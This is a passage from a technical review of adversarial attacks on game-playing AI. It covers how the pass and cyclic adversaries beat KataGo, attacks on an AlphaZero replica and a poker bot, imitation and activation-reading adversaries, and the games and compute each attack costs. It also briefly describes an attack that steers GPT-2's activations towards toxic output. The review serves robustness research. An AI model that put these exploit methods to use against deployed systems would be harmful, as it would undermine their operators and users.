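The walk goes to B, where it is the victim's turn. The victim's network gives reply C a probability of 60 percent and reply D 30 percent, and the random draw picks D. The position after D is not yet in the tree, so the search adds it, and the adversary's network values it at 0.55. B's average rises to (3 · 0.15 + 0.55)/4 = 0.25 over 4 positions. The next walk starts from the top with the new numbers, which favour B by a wider margin, 0.53 to 0.45. In the team's main experiments, the adversary builds a tree of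 600 visits like this before each move, then picks a move at random, with the most-visited moves more likely to be chosen.

Sampling replies from the victim's network lets the adversary plan to exploit the victim's mistakes. Suppose a move wins at once if the victim passes and loses against any other reply, and the victim's policy head gives passing a probability of 90 percent. With sampled replies, the move's average value is close to 0.9. An ordinary search finds the refutation, values the move near 0 and avoids it.

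The forecast underestimates a KataGo that searches before it moves, because drawing replies from the policy head models a KataGo that does no search. Other versions of the algorithm also simulate the victim's search, which takes much more compute.

Each walk needs only one sampled reply at each of the victim's turns, so in Go the attacker could do without the probabilities. A copy of the victim that accepted any position and returned one move would be enough, although the attacker would have to query it again whenever a walk returned to the same position. Timbers and colleagues make a similar point about their own attack, noting that if a program returns only an action, the attacker can query it repeatedly or train a second network to imitate it. A less accurate model of the victim produces a weaker adversary, but the adversary's wins still give a valid lower bound on exploitability. In Go,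 setting up positions freely probably matters more than reading the network's full output.

### Tricking KataGo into passing

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. A connected group of stones is captured and removed from the board when it has no empty point next to it. A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Each player then counts their own stones and the empty points in areas that only their stones border, and White gets 6.5 extra points for moving second.

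The first adversary trained by Wang and colleagues, the pass-adversary, takes a corner of the board and leaves a few stray stones in the large area that KataGo controls. A human would consider those stones dead, meaning that KataGo could capture them at any time. KataGo's network estimates that KataGo is far ahead, and KataGo passes. The adversary passes too, which ends the game. Under the computer rules used, an empty area that touches stones of both colours counts for neither player, so KataGo gets nothing for most of its territory while the adversary gets its corner.

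The pass-adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the strongest KataGo network playing without search. In a separate sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times and won the other three. In every one of these games, KataGo's value head put its chance of winning above 99.5 percent after KataGo's last move. On average, it predicted a win by about 134 points when KataGo was one move away from losing by 86. The adversary's own small network was much better calibrated, predicting that the adversary would win 98.6 percent of the time when the actual rate was 98.8 percent.

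Some observers argued that KataGo was only passing in a won position, as a polite human would. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off the options that make KataGo behave more like a human. KataGo's network also receives the scoring rules as an input, and it was trained on these rules at least as often as on any other set. KataGo's developer, David Wu, estimated that a few percent of the training games used them, growing to perhaps 10 or 20 percent. So KataGo did make a mistake under rules it had trained on, but the exploit wouldn't work between people, who agree on which stones are dead before they count.

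The attacker probably didn't need to query the network to find this weakness. The team also wrote simple attacks by hand, which pass if KataGo passes and a second pass would win. One, which plays random legal moves around the edge of the board, won 45 percent of its games against the strongest network when KataGo played Black without search. An older network, from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, lost every game without search to a player that makes random legal moves anywhere on the board. That older network was the pass-adversary's first training opponent, so the adversary could probably win games even before it was trained. With 4 visits per move, both KataGo networks resisted all the simple attacks.

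### Capturing a ring of stones

Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo's code so that it passes only if it has no legal moves, or if all its legal moves lie inside territory so secure that the opponent couldn't take it even with many moves in a row. The patch barely changed KataGo's normal strength. Against the original, the patched program won 456 of 1,000 games without search and 461 of 1,000 with 2,048 visits. The pass-adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

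The team repeated the attack against the patched program, training a new adversary from random weights. The new adversary, called the cyclic-adversary, found a different exploit. It places a small group of stones that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds the group with stones that eventually form a closed ring. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo does not defend the ring in time, and the adversary captures it when it has no empty neighbouring points left.

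A Go expert on the team followed one such game move by move, with KataGo playing at 1,600 visits. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning passed 90 percent before move 10. The adversary started the small bait group at move 20 and began to surround KataGo's stones at move 74. KataGo could have saved the ring until move 189, and the expert thought even someone who had played for a few months might have found the right move. Across many games, KataGo's network typically puts its chance of winning above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

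Wu suggested that networks like KataGo's struggle to judge groups that form a ring, which seldom occur in normal play. The team tested this by editing positions. In one position from a real game, changing the colour of a single stone broke the ring. The change moved the score by at most one point and affected neither the best next moves nor which stones would survive. Many KataGo networks still evaluated the two boards very differently, which is good evidence that the ring itself causes the error.

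| Adversary | KataGo version | Visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-adversary | Original | 1 (no search) | 1,048 | 99.9% |
| Cyclic-adversary | Patched | 1 (no search) | 1,048 | 100% |
| Cyclic-adversary | Original | 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| Cyclic-adversary | Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Cyclic-adversary | Original | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |

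Tests against the original program were necessary because the patch had created a new weakness. In some Go positions, called seki, whoever plays first in a contested area loses stones there, so the right move is often to pass. The patched program usually can't pass, so it ends up playing there and losing stones. The team discovered this when they started training another adversary from the weights of an early KataGo network instead of random weights. That adversary repeatedly set up seki, beating the patched program but losing to the original. The starting weights can therefore change which weakness an attack finds, even when the victim and the algorithm stay the same.

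### Access that "gray-box" leaves out

The gray-box label covers queries to the victim's network, but the attack on KataGo depended on at least four other things.

Both adversaries trained against older versions of KataGo. The cyclic-adversary spent the first eleven of its 28 training stages playing networks of increasing strength, all without search, and the pass-adversary faced six networks. An attacker has these opponents only if the developer publishes old versions or the attacker kept copies. The early stages probably did little to point the adversary to the final weakness, because strategies that beat the earliest network did poorly against later ones. Exploits also transferred poorly from newer networks to older ones. After long training against the strongest network, the pass-adversary won only about 22 percent of its games against the older network it had started with.

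The attacker also controlled how much the victim searched. In the other 17 stages, the cyclic-adversary played against the strongest network, and Wang and colleagues raised that network's search step by step from 2 visits. To move up a stage, the adversary needed a win rate of 50 percent at first and 75 percent once the victim started to search.

The expert's analysis of games from different points in training suggests why these steps were useful. After about 220 million training steps, the adversary regularly beat the strongest network when it played without search, mostly by capturing large groups that were running out of empty neighbouring points. Most of these groups weren't rings, and the adversary won almost no games against a victim using 4,096 visits. It switched mainly to rings at around 270 million steps. Towards 500 million steps, it learned to set its traps several moves before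 the capture, which made them harder for a searching victim to spot. An attacker who could only play against a server running KataGo at 4,096 visits would have had no easier settings to learn from.

The adversary also needs to query the victim's network during the match to simulate KataGo's replies. The attacker can query a private copy without the opponent's cooperation. The copy should be the version the opponent is running, but the operator of a program on a public server may not say which version that is.

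Finally, the team changed the victim's code to stop it from passing early, then trained the cyclic-adversary against this version. Without the change, the attack might well have kept finding the pass exploit. An attacker without access to the code could perhaps get the same effect by counting wins after an early pass as losses in the adversary's training, but the team didn't test that.

The experiments don't show how much each kind of access contributed. Wang and colleagues compared several ways of simulating the victim but didn't test the same attack without queries, so an attacker who can only play against the victim may also be able to find the cyclic exploit. They considered replacing the queries with a network trained from scratch to imitate the victim, but expected this to require a very large number of games.

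### The attack on a private AlphaZero

Timbers and colleagues attacked a replica of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned Go, chess and shogi by self-play. Like A-MCTS-S, their algorithm, ISMCTS-BR, combines a learned network with a tree search and takes the victim's replies from the victim's policy head. The victim searches with 800 simulations a move in the actual games, so ISMCTS-BR also underestimates its opponent.

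Timbers and colleagues trained two AlphaZero agents, one whose value head learned from the final result of each game and one whose value head learned from estimates made 25 moves ahead. The agent trained on final results won only 23 percent of its games against the other, but it was harder to exploit. An adversary won roughly 20 percent of games against it and roughly 40 percent against the stronger agent. A developer who compared the two only in direct play would have picked the more exploitable one. They add that this may be acceptable if outsiders have too little access to probe the agent for weaknesses.

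Those two win rates come from adversaries that faced 800 simulations throughout training. The researchers then used a curriculum, training the adversary against 1 simulation, then 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800. They report that this raised the results to "around 90%" but do not state the search setting in the text. Wang and colleagues give 90 percent against AlphaZero without search and 65 percent at 800 simulations, which they read off a plot in the paper. The 65 percent figure is the better comparison for KataGo at 4,096 visits, although the programs, search settings and training budgets all differ.

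This attack worked without older versions of the victim, since every stage of the curriculum used the finished program. Even without a curriculum, the adversary found ways to beat a victim using 800 simulations. The scoring software left dead stones on the board in at least one of these Go experiments, which may have made those wins easier to find, much as it did for the pass-adversary. Learning to capture a ring under the same conditions could be much harder.

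The same algorithm gets more out of its queries in poker than it does in Go. Poker players hide their cards, so the adversary has to guess which cards the victim holds before it can plan. The victim's policy makes an exact calculation possible through Bayes' rule:

Pr(cards | actions) ∝ Pr(cards) · Pr(actions | cards)

Suppose the victim is equally likely to hold a strong or a weak hand, and bets 80 percent of the time with a strong one and 20 percent with a weak one. After a bet, the chance that the hand is strong is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2), or 80 percent. An attacker who can only play has to estimate those betting rates from the hands the victim reveals, while one who can query the network can get them directly. A single sampled action isn't enough to determine the rates, so reading the network's probabilities helps more than it does in Go.

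With full query access, the adversary beat a reconstruction of Slumbot, a strong poker program, by 1.26 big blinds a hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). An older method that used hand-written poker rules won about 4 big blinds a hand from the original Slumbot, but only when its designers restricted it to checking or calling in the first two betting rounds. Without that restriction, it won less than 0.8. Although the two victims were not identical, the gap between 1.26 and 4 suggests that an attacker with full query access can still miss most of the winnings available against a victim.

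### What outsiders could check

Anyone can download KataGo, its older networks and the attack code of Wang and colleagues, and play through the published game records. The team also ran the cyclic-adversary on a public Go server, where visitors could confirm that novices beat it and that it beat other programs. Wu independently confirmed both exploits, and many others in the computer Go community confirmed the ring exploit. Human players later captured rings by hand against KataGo, ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai. They needed no access to a network during the game, so accepting their wins doesn't require trusting the team's software.

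Outside researchers could not repeat the AlphaZero attack, because the victim is proprietary and each experiment used roughly 128 of Google's specialised TPU chips just to generate games. Readers have the description of the algorithm and its results on small games, where the researchers could calculate the right answer. This is decent evidence that the method works, but outsiders can't replay the Go matches or look for the same weakness in the victim.

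Outsiders can't be sure how strong the victim was. Wang and colleagues estimated its strength by chaining together published results against other programs and human players. The chain starting from GnuGo, a weak open-source program, placed the replica at 800 simulations among the top 300 players in the world. The chain starting from Pachi, a stronger program, placed it either in the top 100 or close to the best human, depending on the settings. A third chain, through the match that an earlier DeepMind program won against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, placed it slightly above Lee. All three chains assume that ratings are transitive over very large gaps in strength. The researchers who attacked the replica told Wang's team privately that they had trained it with the original AlphaZero code and that its strength matched the original runs, but they never tested it against KataGo or a human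 player.

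## Does a more accurate model of the victim make a stronger attack?

An adversary that plans ahead has to predict the victim's replies, and its plan can fail if it predicts wrongly. A-MCTS-S, the search algorithm used in both KataGo exploits, samples each reply from KataGo's policy head, so it plans as if KataGo didn't search. Wang and colleagues also tried more accurate predictions, which turned some losing match-ups into winning ones but took far more computation. Other researchers have trained a network to imitate the victim, or let the adversary read the victim's internal activations.

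### Ways to predict KataGo's reply

A Go board has eight equivalent orientations, counting rotations and mirror images. KataGo's network gives slightly different answers for each. When KataGo plays without search, or evaluates the current position at the start of a search, it therefore averages the network's move probabilities over several randomly chosen orientations:

π_avg(x) = (1/|S|) · Σ g⁻¹(π(g(x))), summed over the orientations g in S

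Here g reorients the board x, π is the policy head, g⁻¹ maps its output back to the original orientation, and S is the random sample of orientations. A-MCTS-S skips the averaging, so it isn't quite an exact model even of KataGo without search. A-MCTS-S++ includes it, so each prediction takes up to eight times as much compute.

Both versions ignore KataGo's search, which is a much bigger omission. The recursive version, A-MCTS-R, simulates that search. Whenever the adversary's search reaches a position where KataGo is to move, it runs a separate tree search with KataGo's algorithm and network, and follows the move this inner search picks. The prediction is as good as it can be if the inner search uses the victim's visit count and other settings, but the real move may still differ because KataGo's search is partly random.

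A-MCTS-S needs only a single sampled move, whereas full simulation needs the victim's policy and value heads, its search program and the program's settings, all of which are public for KataGo. To get the same effect against a closed program, an attacker would need the program to accept any position and return the move it would play after a full search. Full simulation also multiplies the adversary's computation by the victim's visit count. An adversary that examines 600 positions per move against KataGo at 4,096 visits would have to run KataGo's network about 2.5 million times for every move it makes.

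Wang and colleagues proposed a method that needs less compute, A-MCTS-VM (for "victim model"), but did not test it. The attacker copies KataGo's network and fine-tunes the copy to predict the moves KataGo plays against the adversary. KataGo searches before choosing those moves, so the copy could learn some of the search's effect and reproduce it in one evaluation. It would also train on the strange positions the adversary creates, which were rare in KataGo's own training. But the attacker needs white-box access to copy the weights.

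| Method | Predicted reply | Access to the victim | Network evaluations per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MCTS-S | Random draw from the policy head | Queries | 1 |
| A-MCTS-S++ | Random draw from the policy head, averaged over orientations | Queries | Up to 8 |
| A-MCTS-R | Result of a simulated search | Queries, plus the search program and its settings | The victim's visit count |
| A-MCTS-VM (untested) | Random draw from a fine-tuned copy | The weights | 1, after extra training |

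### When full simulation helps

The pass-adversary, which trained only against versions of KataGo without search, had the largest measured gain. Using 200 visits of its own and A-MCTS-S, it won all 160 games against the strongest KataGo network without search, but only 15.3 percent against the same network at 8 visits. Switching to A-MCTS-R, with the same victim and adversary network, raised the 8-visit win rate to 87.8 percent. The weakness was therefore still there at 8 visits, and most of the losses with A-MCTS-S came from predicting KataGo's replies badly.

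Against KataGo at 16 visits, the pass-adversary won only 8 percent of games even with A-MCTS-R, and at 32 or more visits it couldn't exploit KataGo at all. Poor prediction can't explain this, because the simulation was as accurate as possible. Either KataGo at 16 visits seldom passes too early, or the adversary's own network, which had never trained against a searching opponent, couldn't steer the game into positions where KataGo would pass too early.

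Giving the adversary more A-MCTS-S visits to make up for a rough prediction did not raise its win rate against the 8-visit victim. This makes sense, since a longer search still relies on the same wrong predictions of the victim's replies.

Full simulation also helped an older version of the cyclic-adversary, which had trained for 498 million steps against victims that used at most 256 visits. When this version used A-MCTS-S++ with 200 visits, it won less often as the victim searched more, but it won every game with A-MCTS-R.

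The final cyclic-adversary had trained against victims with up to 131,072 visits, and it gained nothing from A-MCTS-R at any victim setting up to 128 visits. Its win rate with A-MCTS-S was already so high that predicting the victim more accurately could hardly raise it. Above 128 visits, where there might have been more room for improvement, the team found that A-MCTS-R required too much compute to run. The final adversary therefore didn't need an accurate model against a lightly searching KataGo, but the result doesn't settle whether one would help against a heavily searching KataGo.

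Against KataGo at 4,096 visits, A-MCTS-S++ did no better than A-MCTS-S, probably because averaging over orientations corrects a small error but not the larger one. The adversary did best with 128 to 600 visits of its own, and more may have hurt. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the strategy doesn't benefit from looking further ahead. Another possibility is that deeper search relies on longer chains of predicted replies, which are more likely to contain a mistake, but they didn't test this.

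The team's Go expert also reviewed ten games that the cyclic-adversary lost against KataGo at 1,600 visits. In every one, the adversary had set up a ring, or a ring with one stone missing. In four games it could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn, but it let KataGo save the stones. Some of these mistakes came from modelling KataGo without search. The adversary's search predicted that KataGo would leave the ring undefended, so delaying the capture appeared safe. When the team used A-MCTS-R in such positions, the adversary made the right move.

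A made-up example shows the arithmetic. Suppose capturing the ring now gives the adversary a 90 percent chance of winning. Playing elsewhere first raises this to 97 percent if KataGo ignores the ring, but lowers it to 5 percent if KataGo rescues it. The policy head gives the rescue a probability of 5 percent, while KataGo with search would find it 80 percent of the time. The value of waiting is then

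predicted: 0.95 · 0.97 + 0.05 · 0.05 ≈ 0.92

actual: 0.20 · 0.97 + 0.80 · 0.05 ≈ 0.23

The adversary waits, because 0.92 is more than 0.90, and usually loses. The size of the error depends on how often search changes the victim's reply. When search doesn't change the reply, A-MCTS-S predicts it just as well as A-MCTS-R. KataGo usually misjudges a ring with or without search, which is probably why A-MCTS-S works so well for the ring exploit despite using less compute.

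In the other six lost games, the adversary never had a clear chance to capture. KataGo broke out of the encirclement, either by capturing some of the surrounding stones or by connecting to another group. A better model might have helped the adversary build a tighter encirclement, but the expert did not attribute any part of these losses to poor prediction.

### Simulating only part of the search

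The attacker can also simulate the victim's search with far fewer visits than the victim uses. Wang and colleagues tested this using 50 games against KataGo at one million visits, of which the final adversary had won 82 percent. The expert went through the nine losses and found five in which the adversary had at some point held a position it could have won with perfect play. The team had the adversary choose its move again from the last such position in each of these games, simulating KataGo with between 1 and 100,000 visits. The adversary's own search stayed at 600 visits.

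| Simulated visits | Positions with the correct move, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 100 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 4 |
| 100,000 | 5 |

With one visit, the inner search is simply the policy head, and the adversary repeated its mistake in all five positions, so the original errors were not just unlucky random choices. With ten simulated visits, a hundred-thousandth of the victim's real search, the adversary corrected two of the five mistakes.

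Simulating 100 visits adds about 600 × 100 = 60,000 network evaluations to each of the adversary's moves, or 6 percent of the victim's million evaluations. Simulating the full million visits would take 600 million evaluations, 600 times as many as the victim uses.

If every corrected move had led to a win, the adversary would have won 46 of the 50 games with 100,000 simulated visits and 44 with 100 visits, instead of 41. These figures are optimistic because the adversary would still have had to play the rest of each game correctly, and its play in winning positions is far from perfect. The test also covered only games that the adversary lost, so it couldn't detect new mistakes that a partial simulation might make in the 41 wins.

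A test on complete games avoids this problem but is less precise. The team matched a slightly weaker adversary (503 million training steps, 128 visits) against KataGo at 8,192 visits and varied how many of KataGo's visits the adversary simulated. The win rate tended to rise with the number of simulated visits, though not at every step. Each setting had only 48 games, which gives a standard error of about 7 percentage points when the win rate is near one half. Two settings could therefore differ by up to about 20 points by chance. Wang and colleagues recommend partial simulation for future attacks on victims that search heavily, including during the adversary's training.

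### Why a falling win rate is hard to interpret

The cyclic-adversary beat the original KataGo in 97.3 percent of games at 4,096 visits, 82 percent at one million and 72 percent at ten million. The drop from 4,096 to one million is too large to be chance. The drop from one million to ten million might be chance, because the team played only 50 games at each of those settings and the 95 percent confidence intervals overlap, running from about 69 to 91 percent and from about 58 to 84 percent. An appendix to the same paper gives a win rate of 76.7 percent at ten million visits but not the number of games.

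The victims also differed in how many parallel search threads they used. Ten million visits take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware, so the team ran KataGo on 1,024 threads at that setting and on 10 threads at one million visits. KataGo normally used one thread elsewhere. More threads tend to weaken it at the same visit count, so a single-threaded victim with ten million visits might have resisted the attack better.

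Even a clean measurement would leave open why the adversary wins less often. The obvious explanation is that search makes KataGo sounder, meaning that it judges dangerous positions more accurately. Wang and colleagues list three alternatives:

- A-MCTS-S and A-MCTS-S++ predict a victim that doesn't search, so their predictions get worse as the real victim searches more.
- The victim becomes less familiar. The final adversary had never trained against more than 131,072 visits, and a program with a million or more may play differently.
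- The victim may form rings less often without judging them any better. The team compares this to a person who dislikes mushrooms, who is less likely to eat a poisonous one but can't tell which are poisonous.

As a rough estimate from the game reviews, prediction error could account for up to 10 of the 18 percentage points that separate the adversary from a perfect score, because five of its nine losses at one million visits came from positions it might have won with better predictions. The same problem affects later work by Tseng and colleagues, who tested their defences with adversaries that use 600 visits and take the victim's replies from its network. A defended program that resists better with more search may therefore be benefiting partly from the adversary's poorer predictions.

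To remove some of the alternative explanations, Wang and colleagues tested KataGo without the adversary. They took positions from games that KataGo had lost to the older cyclic-adversary at 1,600 visits. In each of ten games, the expert found the last position from which KataGo could still have won, choosing cases where the good and bad moves were fairly clear-cut. The team then gave KataGo each position with increasing numbers of visits and recorded which move it ranked highest. The adversary's predictions and training can't affect the answer in this test, and KataGo's tendency to form a ring can't either, because the ring is already on the board.

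| KataGo's visits | Correct | Inconclusive | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

An inconclusive move postpones the decision, for example by making a threat that the opponent has to answer. We can learn little from the row for 1,600 visits, because the team chose positions where KataGo had gone wrong at that setting, so we would expect some improvement on a second attempt. But the number of correct moves keeps growing up to 500,000 visits, which is good evidence that search improves KataGo's judgement of rings.

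These positions contain traps set by an adversary that had trained against at most 256 visits, and the final adversary sets deeper ones. In 25 wins by the older adversary and 25 by the final one against KataGo at ten million visits, the expert counted the moves between KataGo's last chance to save the game and the capture. The average was 6.36 for the older adversary and 8.36 for the final one, a difference that chance alone would produce about 1.4 percent of the time. Six of the older adversary's traps took only three moves, while none of the final adversary's took fewer than five. KataGo solved five of those six with 500,000 visits and needed between one million and 2.5 million for the sixth.

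The longer traps are much harder for KataGo to avoid. The team picked five games in which the adversary had beaten KataGo at one million visits, went back to the last position from which KataGo could have won, and gave it one billion visits. It still chose a losing move in all five. So part of the fall in win rate reflects KataGo's better judgement, but an adversary that trains against more search can learn to set traps that the search doesn't detect.

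### Learning a model from the victim's moves

An attacker who can't query the victim's network can try to build a substitute for it. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022), in *Imitating Opponent to Win*, did this for the four MuJoCo robot games that Gleave and colleagues had used. They trained a second network, the imitator, to act like the victim. At every timestep the imitator predicts the victim's next action, and the adversary receives this prediction as an extra input. The adversary learns how to respond to these predictions through ordinary reinforcement learning, without searching ahead.

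The imitator learns by a method called generative adversarial imitation learning. Another network, the discriminator D, estimates how likely it is that a given action in a given state came from the real victim. The imitator then plays its own matches against the adversary and earns more reward the higher D rates its actions. The attacker updates all the networks in a loop:

1. The adversary plays the real victim, and the attacker records the victim's states and actions.
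2. The discriminator trains to distinguish these records from the imitator's behavior.
3. The imitator trains to get higher ratings from the discriminator.
4. The adversary trains, with the imitator's predictions as input, to maximize its own reward minus the victim's.

The imitator and the adversary depend on each other. The imitator can only learn how the victim behaves in situations the adversary creates, which change as the adversary improves. Bui and colleagues prove that an imitator trained alongside one adversary remains nearly as good against another if the two adversaries act alike. The guarantee weakens with the square root of the KL divergence between them. But the bound contains a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 for a discount factor γ of 0.99. It therefore supports the idea that training will eventually stabilize, but gives little information about how accurate the imitator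 is at any particular moment.

Another version of the method makes the imitator less faithful on purpose. Its reward at each step is

log D(s, a) − r_adv(s)

where r_adv is the adversary's reward, so the imitator also tries to make the adversary lose. Bui and colleagues introduced this because there is little data on the victim early in training. The adversary then prepares for an opponent that resembles the victim but resists harder.

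Guo and colleagues' 2021 attack is the closest comparison that doesn't use an imitator, because it also rewards the adversary for reducing the victim's reward. Each win rate in the table comes from 1,000 games.

| Game | Ordinary opponent | Gleave and colleagues' attack | Guo and colleagues' attack | With imitator | With imitator that also resists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 28% | 48% | 80% | 85% | 89% |
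| You Shall Not Pass | 38% | 56% | 68% | 58% | 67% |
| Sumo Humans | 7% | 22% | 36% | 73% | 72% |
| Sumo Ants | 39% | 10% | 2% | 2% | 3% |

Imitating the victim gives a clear gain in Sumo Humans, where the win rate doubles from 36 to 73 percent. It adds 5 to 9 percentage points in Kick and Defend and nothing in You Shall Not Pass. The better imitator version beats Gleave's attack by 11 to 51 points in these three games, but much of that comes from the change of reward, since Guo's attack has no imitator and already does much better than Gleave's. In Sumo Ants, all the attacks win less often than an ordinary opponent, because the victim can usually get a draw by jumping to the ground without touching the other robot. The attacks with an imitator win or draw about 80 percent of those games, as does Guo's.

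The less faithful imitator did better than the faithful one in Kick and Defend and You Shall Not Pass, and about equally well in the sumo games. So the most accurate model of the victim isn't necessarily the most useful for training an adversary.

To check that the predictions matter, Bui and colleagues "blinded" the trained adversaries by zeroing the part of their input that describes the victim. In Sumo Humans, the win rate of Gleave's adversary fell from 22 percent to zero and that of Guo's from 36 to 1, while that of the adversary with the faithful imitator fell only from 73 to 69. The small drop shows that the predictions carry a lot of information about the victim. The imitator still received the full state of the match, so a blinded adversary could infer from the predicted actions where the victim was and what it was doing. In You Shall Not Pass, Guo's adversary won 65 percent blinded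 and 68 percent sighted, so it hardly used its view of the victim, which may be why predicting the victim's actions didn't help there. The Kick and Defend results are identical with and without blinding for all five adversaries, which looks like a copying error.

This attack needs the victim's exact action at every timestep, along with the victim's reward, but it never queries the victim's network on positions the attacker chooses. In Go, the opponent's moves are visible on the board. A robot's actions are the torques at its joints, which an opponent can't observe directly. Wang and colleagues note that Bui's imitators needed tens of millions of timesteps to copy these robot controllers, and they expect imitation in Go to take even more.

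### Reading the victim's internal state

With access to the victim's network during the match, the attacker doesn't need an imitator, because the network itself can supply what the victim is about to do. Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, gave adversaries this information in Google Research Football, a simulated football game in which each agent controls a team of eleven players. At every timestep the victim's network processes the current state, and the adversary receives some of the results before choosing its own action in the same timestep. Casper and colleagues compared four adversaries:

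- a black-box adversary, which sees only the game
- one that also sees the victim's probabilities over its 19 possible actions, and its value estimate
- one that also sees the activations of the last layer before those outputs
- one that sees all of these

The adversary that sees only action probabilities and a value estimate needs no more than gray-box access. Only reading the activations requires white-box access.

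The victim's action probabilities indicate its likely next move. In a zero-sum game, the victim's value estimate is roughly the negative of the adversary's own, so the adversary has much less to learn about how good a position is. The activations summarize how the victim represents the whole state of the match. The adversary receives these as input, and the attacker does not compute gradients through the victim.

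Casper and colleagues trained 20 victims for 50 million timesteps each, half against a rule-based program and half against another trained agent. They trained the adversaries from random weights for 50 million timesteps and scored them in net points per game. All three adversaries with extra information did significantly better than the black-box one, both early in training and at the end. The p-value was 0.006 for the adversary that saw the victim's action probabilities and value estimate, and 0.00002 or less for the two that saw activations. Those two were as good after 5 million timesteps as the black-box adversary was after 50 million.

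Part of the tenfold reduction in training may have little to do with the victim's weaknesses. The adversary starts from random weights and has to learn to play football from images of the pitch. The victim's network has already learned to interpret those images over 50 million timesteps, so its activations would probably be useful to any new player. Giving an adversary the activations of a trained agent it wasn't playing against would show how much of the gain comes from knowing this particular victim. None of the four adversaries was trained this way.

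The paper also attacks GPT-2, a small language model, by training a policy that changes the model's activations to make it produce toxic text. White-box access gave a modest advantage here. Policies that could see the activations learned faster than those that couldn't, but both did about equally well after 150,000 timesteps. The "black-box" policies could still alter the activations, so they had far more power than an opponent who can only play a game.

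Training against a stronger attacker might also make a victim more robust, but the evidence conflicts. A workshop version of *White-Box Adversarial Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Casper, Hadfield-Menell and Kreiman, trained simulated running and hopping robots against adversaries that disturbed their movements. Robots that faced white-box adversaries coped better when the researchers later changed their mass or the friction of the ground. The fuller paper, which tested only the running robot, found no clear improvement over training with black-box adversaries.

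## How many games and queries does an attack take?

Extra access often makes an attack cheaper. Reading the victim's activations, for example, cut the training timesteps that the football adversaries needed tenfold. But timesteps measure only one of the things an attacker has to spend, and an attack that is cheap by one measure can be very expensive by another. There are four budgets to keep apart:

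- games: how many games the adversary plays against the victim during training
- queries: how many positions the attacker runs through the victim's network to plan the adversary's moves
- training compute: all the processor time that training takes, including the victim's side of the games if the attacker runs the victim
- match search: how much computation the adversary uses for each move once it has finished training

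### Games and training compute

Wang and colleagues estimated the number of training games and the compute used for their two adversaries and for KataGo. They measured compute in V100 GPU-days, each equal to one Nvidia V100 chip running for a day. The last column is compute divided by games.

| Program | Training games | V100 GPU-days | GPU time per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-adversary | 91,800 | 20.4 | 19 seconds |
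| Cyclic-adversary | 1.01 million | 2,223 | 190 seconds |
| KataGo | 56.6 million | At least 15,881 | At least 24 seconds |

The pass-adversary used 0.16 percent as many games as KataGo and 0.13 percent as much compute. The cyclic-adversary used less than 2 percent as many games as KataGo but 14 percent as much compute, because its average game took ten times as much GPU time as the pass-adversary's.

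The difference comes from how deeply the victim searches. Suppose each side makes m moves in a game. The adversary examines a positions before each of its moves and the victim examines v. One evaluation costs c_adv on the adversary's network and c_vic on the victim's. Generating a training game then costs roughly

m · [ a · (c_adv + c_vic) + v · c_vic ]

The first term covers the adversary's planning, which uses its own network and queries the victim's, and the second covers the victim's search. In these experiments, a is 600, and one evaluation takes about 0.7 billion arithmetic operations on the adversary's network and 33.4 billion on the strongest KataGo network.

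If the victim doesn't search, nearly all the compute goes to the adversary's planning, and 98 percent of that goes to simulating the victim's replies. When the victim searches with 4,096 visits, its search takes almost seven times as much compute as the planning. At 131,072 visits, the number used in the last stage of the cyclic-adversary's training, a game takes roughly 200 times as much compute as one against the same network without search. These ratios are approximate because KataGo reuses stored evaluations, which David Wu estimates saves 20 to 50 percent of the compute in a search. KataGo itself trained with much shallower searches, using 1,500 visits for fully searched moves and 250 for the rest in the later part of its training.

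The victim's search doesn't change the number of games or queries, but it adds to the attacker's compute unless the victim runs on another company's server.

The 14 percent figure is probably a little too high as a share of KataGo's training. KataGo's documentation gives 6,730 GPU-days for an earlier phase, and Wang and colleagues scaled this up by the amount of training data produced since to get 15,881 GPU-days. That total would be a lower bound, because they assumed that the later data took at least as much compute per row. The 14 percent figure is too low as an estimate of the compute needed to discover the exploit, because it includes only the run that produced the final adversary and not others, such as the one that started from an early KataGo network and found only the seki weakness.

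Both adversaries trained on boards from 7 by 7 to 19 by 19 points, and only 35 percent of the games used the full-size board. The cyclic-adversary wins only on boards of at least 12 by 12, where it has room to set up a ring, so about 11 percent of its training games were on boards too small for its exploit to work.

### One account, one game at a time

If an attacker had no copy of KataGo and had to play against it through a single online account, one game at a time, at ten minutes a game, the cyclic-adversary's 1.01 million games would take about 19 years. The pass-adversary's 91,800 games would take about a year and nine months.

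An attacker with a downloaded copy can run many games in parallel. Training the cyclic-adversary would take about three weeks on 100 V100 chips, and training the pass-adversary would take about three weeks on one. The same attack is therefore easy against a downloaded program but impractical through a single rate-limited account.

Ten minutes is also too short for a game in the later stages. Ten million visits take an hour or more on high-end consumer hardware, which works out to fewer than 2,800 visits per second. At that speed, a victim using 131,072 visits needs at least 47 seconds per move, so a game in which it makes 100 moves lasts well over an hour. An attacker with 100 accounts could play the million ten-minute games in about 70 days, but the operator might well notice 100 accounts playing around the clock.

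The 19 years cover only the games. An attacker whose account can only play games cannot query the network, so they could not run Wang's method through it. A method without queries might need many more games.

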